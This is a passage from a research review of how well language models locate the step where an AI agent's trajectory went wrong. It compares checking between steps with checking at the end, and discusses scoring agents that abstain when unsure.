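or the earliest step whose correction would lead to the right result. In one case, the agent matched three labels to the wrong regions in step 1, then passed them to a Python program that calculated a wrong answer. The responsible step is step 1, even though the wrong answer first appeared later.

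To label the steps, two language models first wrote detailed solutions given the right answer, and models suggested where each trajectory had gone wrong. Ten annotators with graduate-level AI training then checked the suggestions and traced each error back to its source. They initially agreed on the responsible step 77.9% of the time and settled the rest by discussion. Liu and colleagues don't describe rerunning the agents from the corrected steps, so the labels rest on the annotators' judgment about what would have happened.

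The table gives the percentage of wrong trajectories for which a model identified the responsible step. The average covers five commercial models.

| Type of error | Trajectories | Random guess | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning, such as inventing a fact or setting the wrong subgoal | 67 | 9.6 | 31.3 | 25.4 | 26.9 | 26.9 |
| Retrieval, such as a bad query or summary | 82 | 8.8 | 26.8 | 45.1 | 30.5 | 34.6 |
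| Reasoning, such as a faulty calculation or inference | 118 | 10.3 | 57.6 | 64.4 | 44.9 | 54.9 |
| Human interaction, where the user supplies false information | 73 | 7.4 | 39.7 | 50.7 | 43.8 | 47.9 |
| Tool use, such as a missing call or wrong argument | 103 | 7.2 | 4.9 | 14.6 | 19.4 | 11.6 |
| All | 443 | 8.7 | 32.7 | 41.1 | 33.4 | 35.7 |

Models found reasoning errors most easily, probably because the faulty step is written out in the trajectory. A missing tool call leaves no text to find, and a wrong argument may look reasonable unless the model keeps track of the environment's state. Eight open models averaged 10.9%, barely better than guessing.

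The models also had trouble telling whether a trajectory was wrong at all. GPT-5 judged 70.6% correctly, but labelling every trajectory as wrong would have scored 63.9%. Its accuracy in finding the responsible step fell from 40.3% in trajectories with up to five steps to 23.9% in those with eleven or more. Showing GPT-5 one step at a time raised its overall accuracy from 32.7% to 42.7% but used more than three times as many tokens.

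These figures understate how well models would do on ordinary trajectories. Liu and colleagues removed every trajectory on which four models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave the same verdict, which would have excluded many easy cases. The models are also from 2025.

Automatic repair can't safely rely on one model's estimate of where an error began. If the agent restarts after the step that introduced the error, the false claim stays in its context. Restarting too early wastes work but still gives the agent a chance to avoid the error. When the step is uncertain, the agent should therefore usually go back further, provided it can undo the actions it has taken since then.

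*LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023) found that models could correct a mistake when they were given its location. The location may be less useful when the mistake is a false belief. An agent that returns to the step where it wrote that the remote was for Apple TV may write the same thing again unless it also searches.

### Checking between steps or only at the end

A check between steps can stop a false claim before later steps use it, while a single check at the end takes less computation. *Marco DeepResearch* (2026) uses both to create training data. A separate agent with web tools checks the result of each sub-task and the final answer, and the main agent repeats any step that fails.

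*Vestrum* (2026) describes a method for designing agent harnesses and reports poor results from checking final answers. One checker compared every answer with the original records and rewrote 82 of 120. It repaired 5 answers and broke 9, so the strict score fell from 29.7% to 26.3%. A more selective version reviewed 44 answers and changed 12, repairing 6 and breaking 4. Another changed 22 answers, improving 2 and making 6 worse. These numbers are small, but they show that a checker can make many changes without improving accuracy. The final design instead checks the notebook the agent works from.

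The figures for checks between steps look much better, though they come from the method's developers. *Cascading Hallucination in Agentic RAG* introduces CHARM, a system that checks facts and consistency at each stage. It reportedly detects 89.4% of spreading errors, with false alarms in 5.3% of cases, and adds about a fifth of a second per stage. It reduced error propagation by 82.1%, compared with 18.5% for detectors that read only the final output.

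That comparison favours CHARM, because a detector that runs at the end can't stop an error from spreading between earlier steps. A fairer test would compare how many final answers are right. The false alarm rate could also be a problem in long tasks. If each step independently had a 5.3% chance of a false alarm, 42% of error-free ten-step attempts would trigger at least one. The researchers also built part of the test data themselves, as a set of adversarial cases.

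### Stopping without an answer

An agent may finish its checks and still not know whether its answer is right. Whether it should give the answer anyway depends on how bad a wrong answer would be. In Luo and colleagues' study, 51.5% of the first solutions that passed the agents' own checks were correct. Under the scoring rule with a 75% threshold, where a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses 3, submitting all of these solutions would score an average of $0.515 - 3 \times 0.485 = -0.94$. An agent whose answer passes its own checks should therefore look for a stronger check and, if it finds none, report that it couldn't establish an answer.

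The same applies when reliable sources conflict and nothing else can resolve the conflict, when a necessary tool is missing, or when further attempts return no new evidence. The report is most useful if it lists what the agent checked and what remains uncertain, so a person can continue from there.

*Beyond Fluency* (Sinha, Das and colleagues, 2026), a position paper by Google staff with no measurements, proposes that agents check whether a plan is possible with the available tools before starting, and require more confidence for riskier actions. It also suggests measuring abstention by precision, the share of refusals that were justified, and recall, the share of impossible tasks that the agent declined. If 20 of 100 tasks are impossible and an agent declines 25, including 15 of the impossible ones, its precision is 60% and its recall is 75%.

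Neither measure shows whether the agent can do the tasks it accepts. Salesforce's agent recognised most of the unanswerable questions in *DeepHalluBench* but got none of the answerable ones right. An evaluation therefore needs to include both kinds of question and score them together.

Rejection accuracy, which Farquhar and colleagues use, measures how often a model is right on the questions it still answers after declining the least certain ones. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 questions right, then declines the 20 with the highest semantic entropy, 14 of which it would have got wrong. It now answers 64 of 80 correctly, or 80%. Its score rises from 40 to 48 if each wrong answer loses a point, but falls from 70 to 64 under ordinary grading, which doesn't penalize wrong answers.
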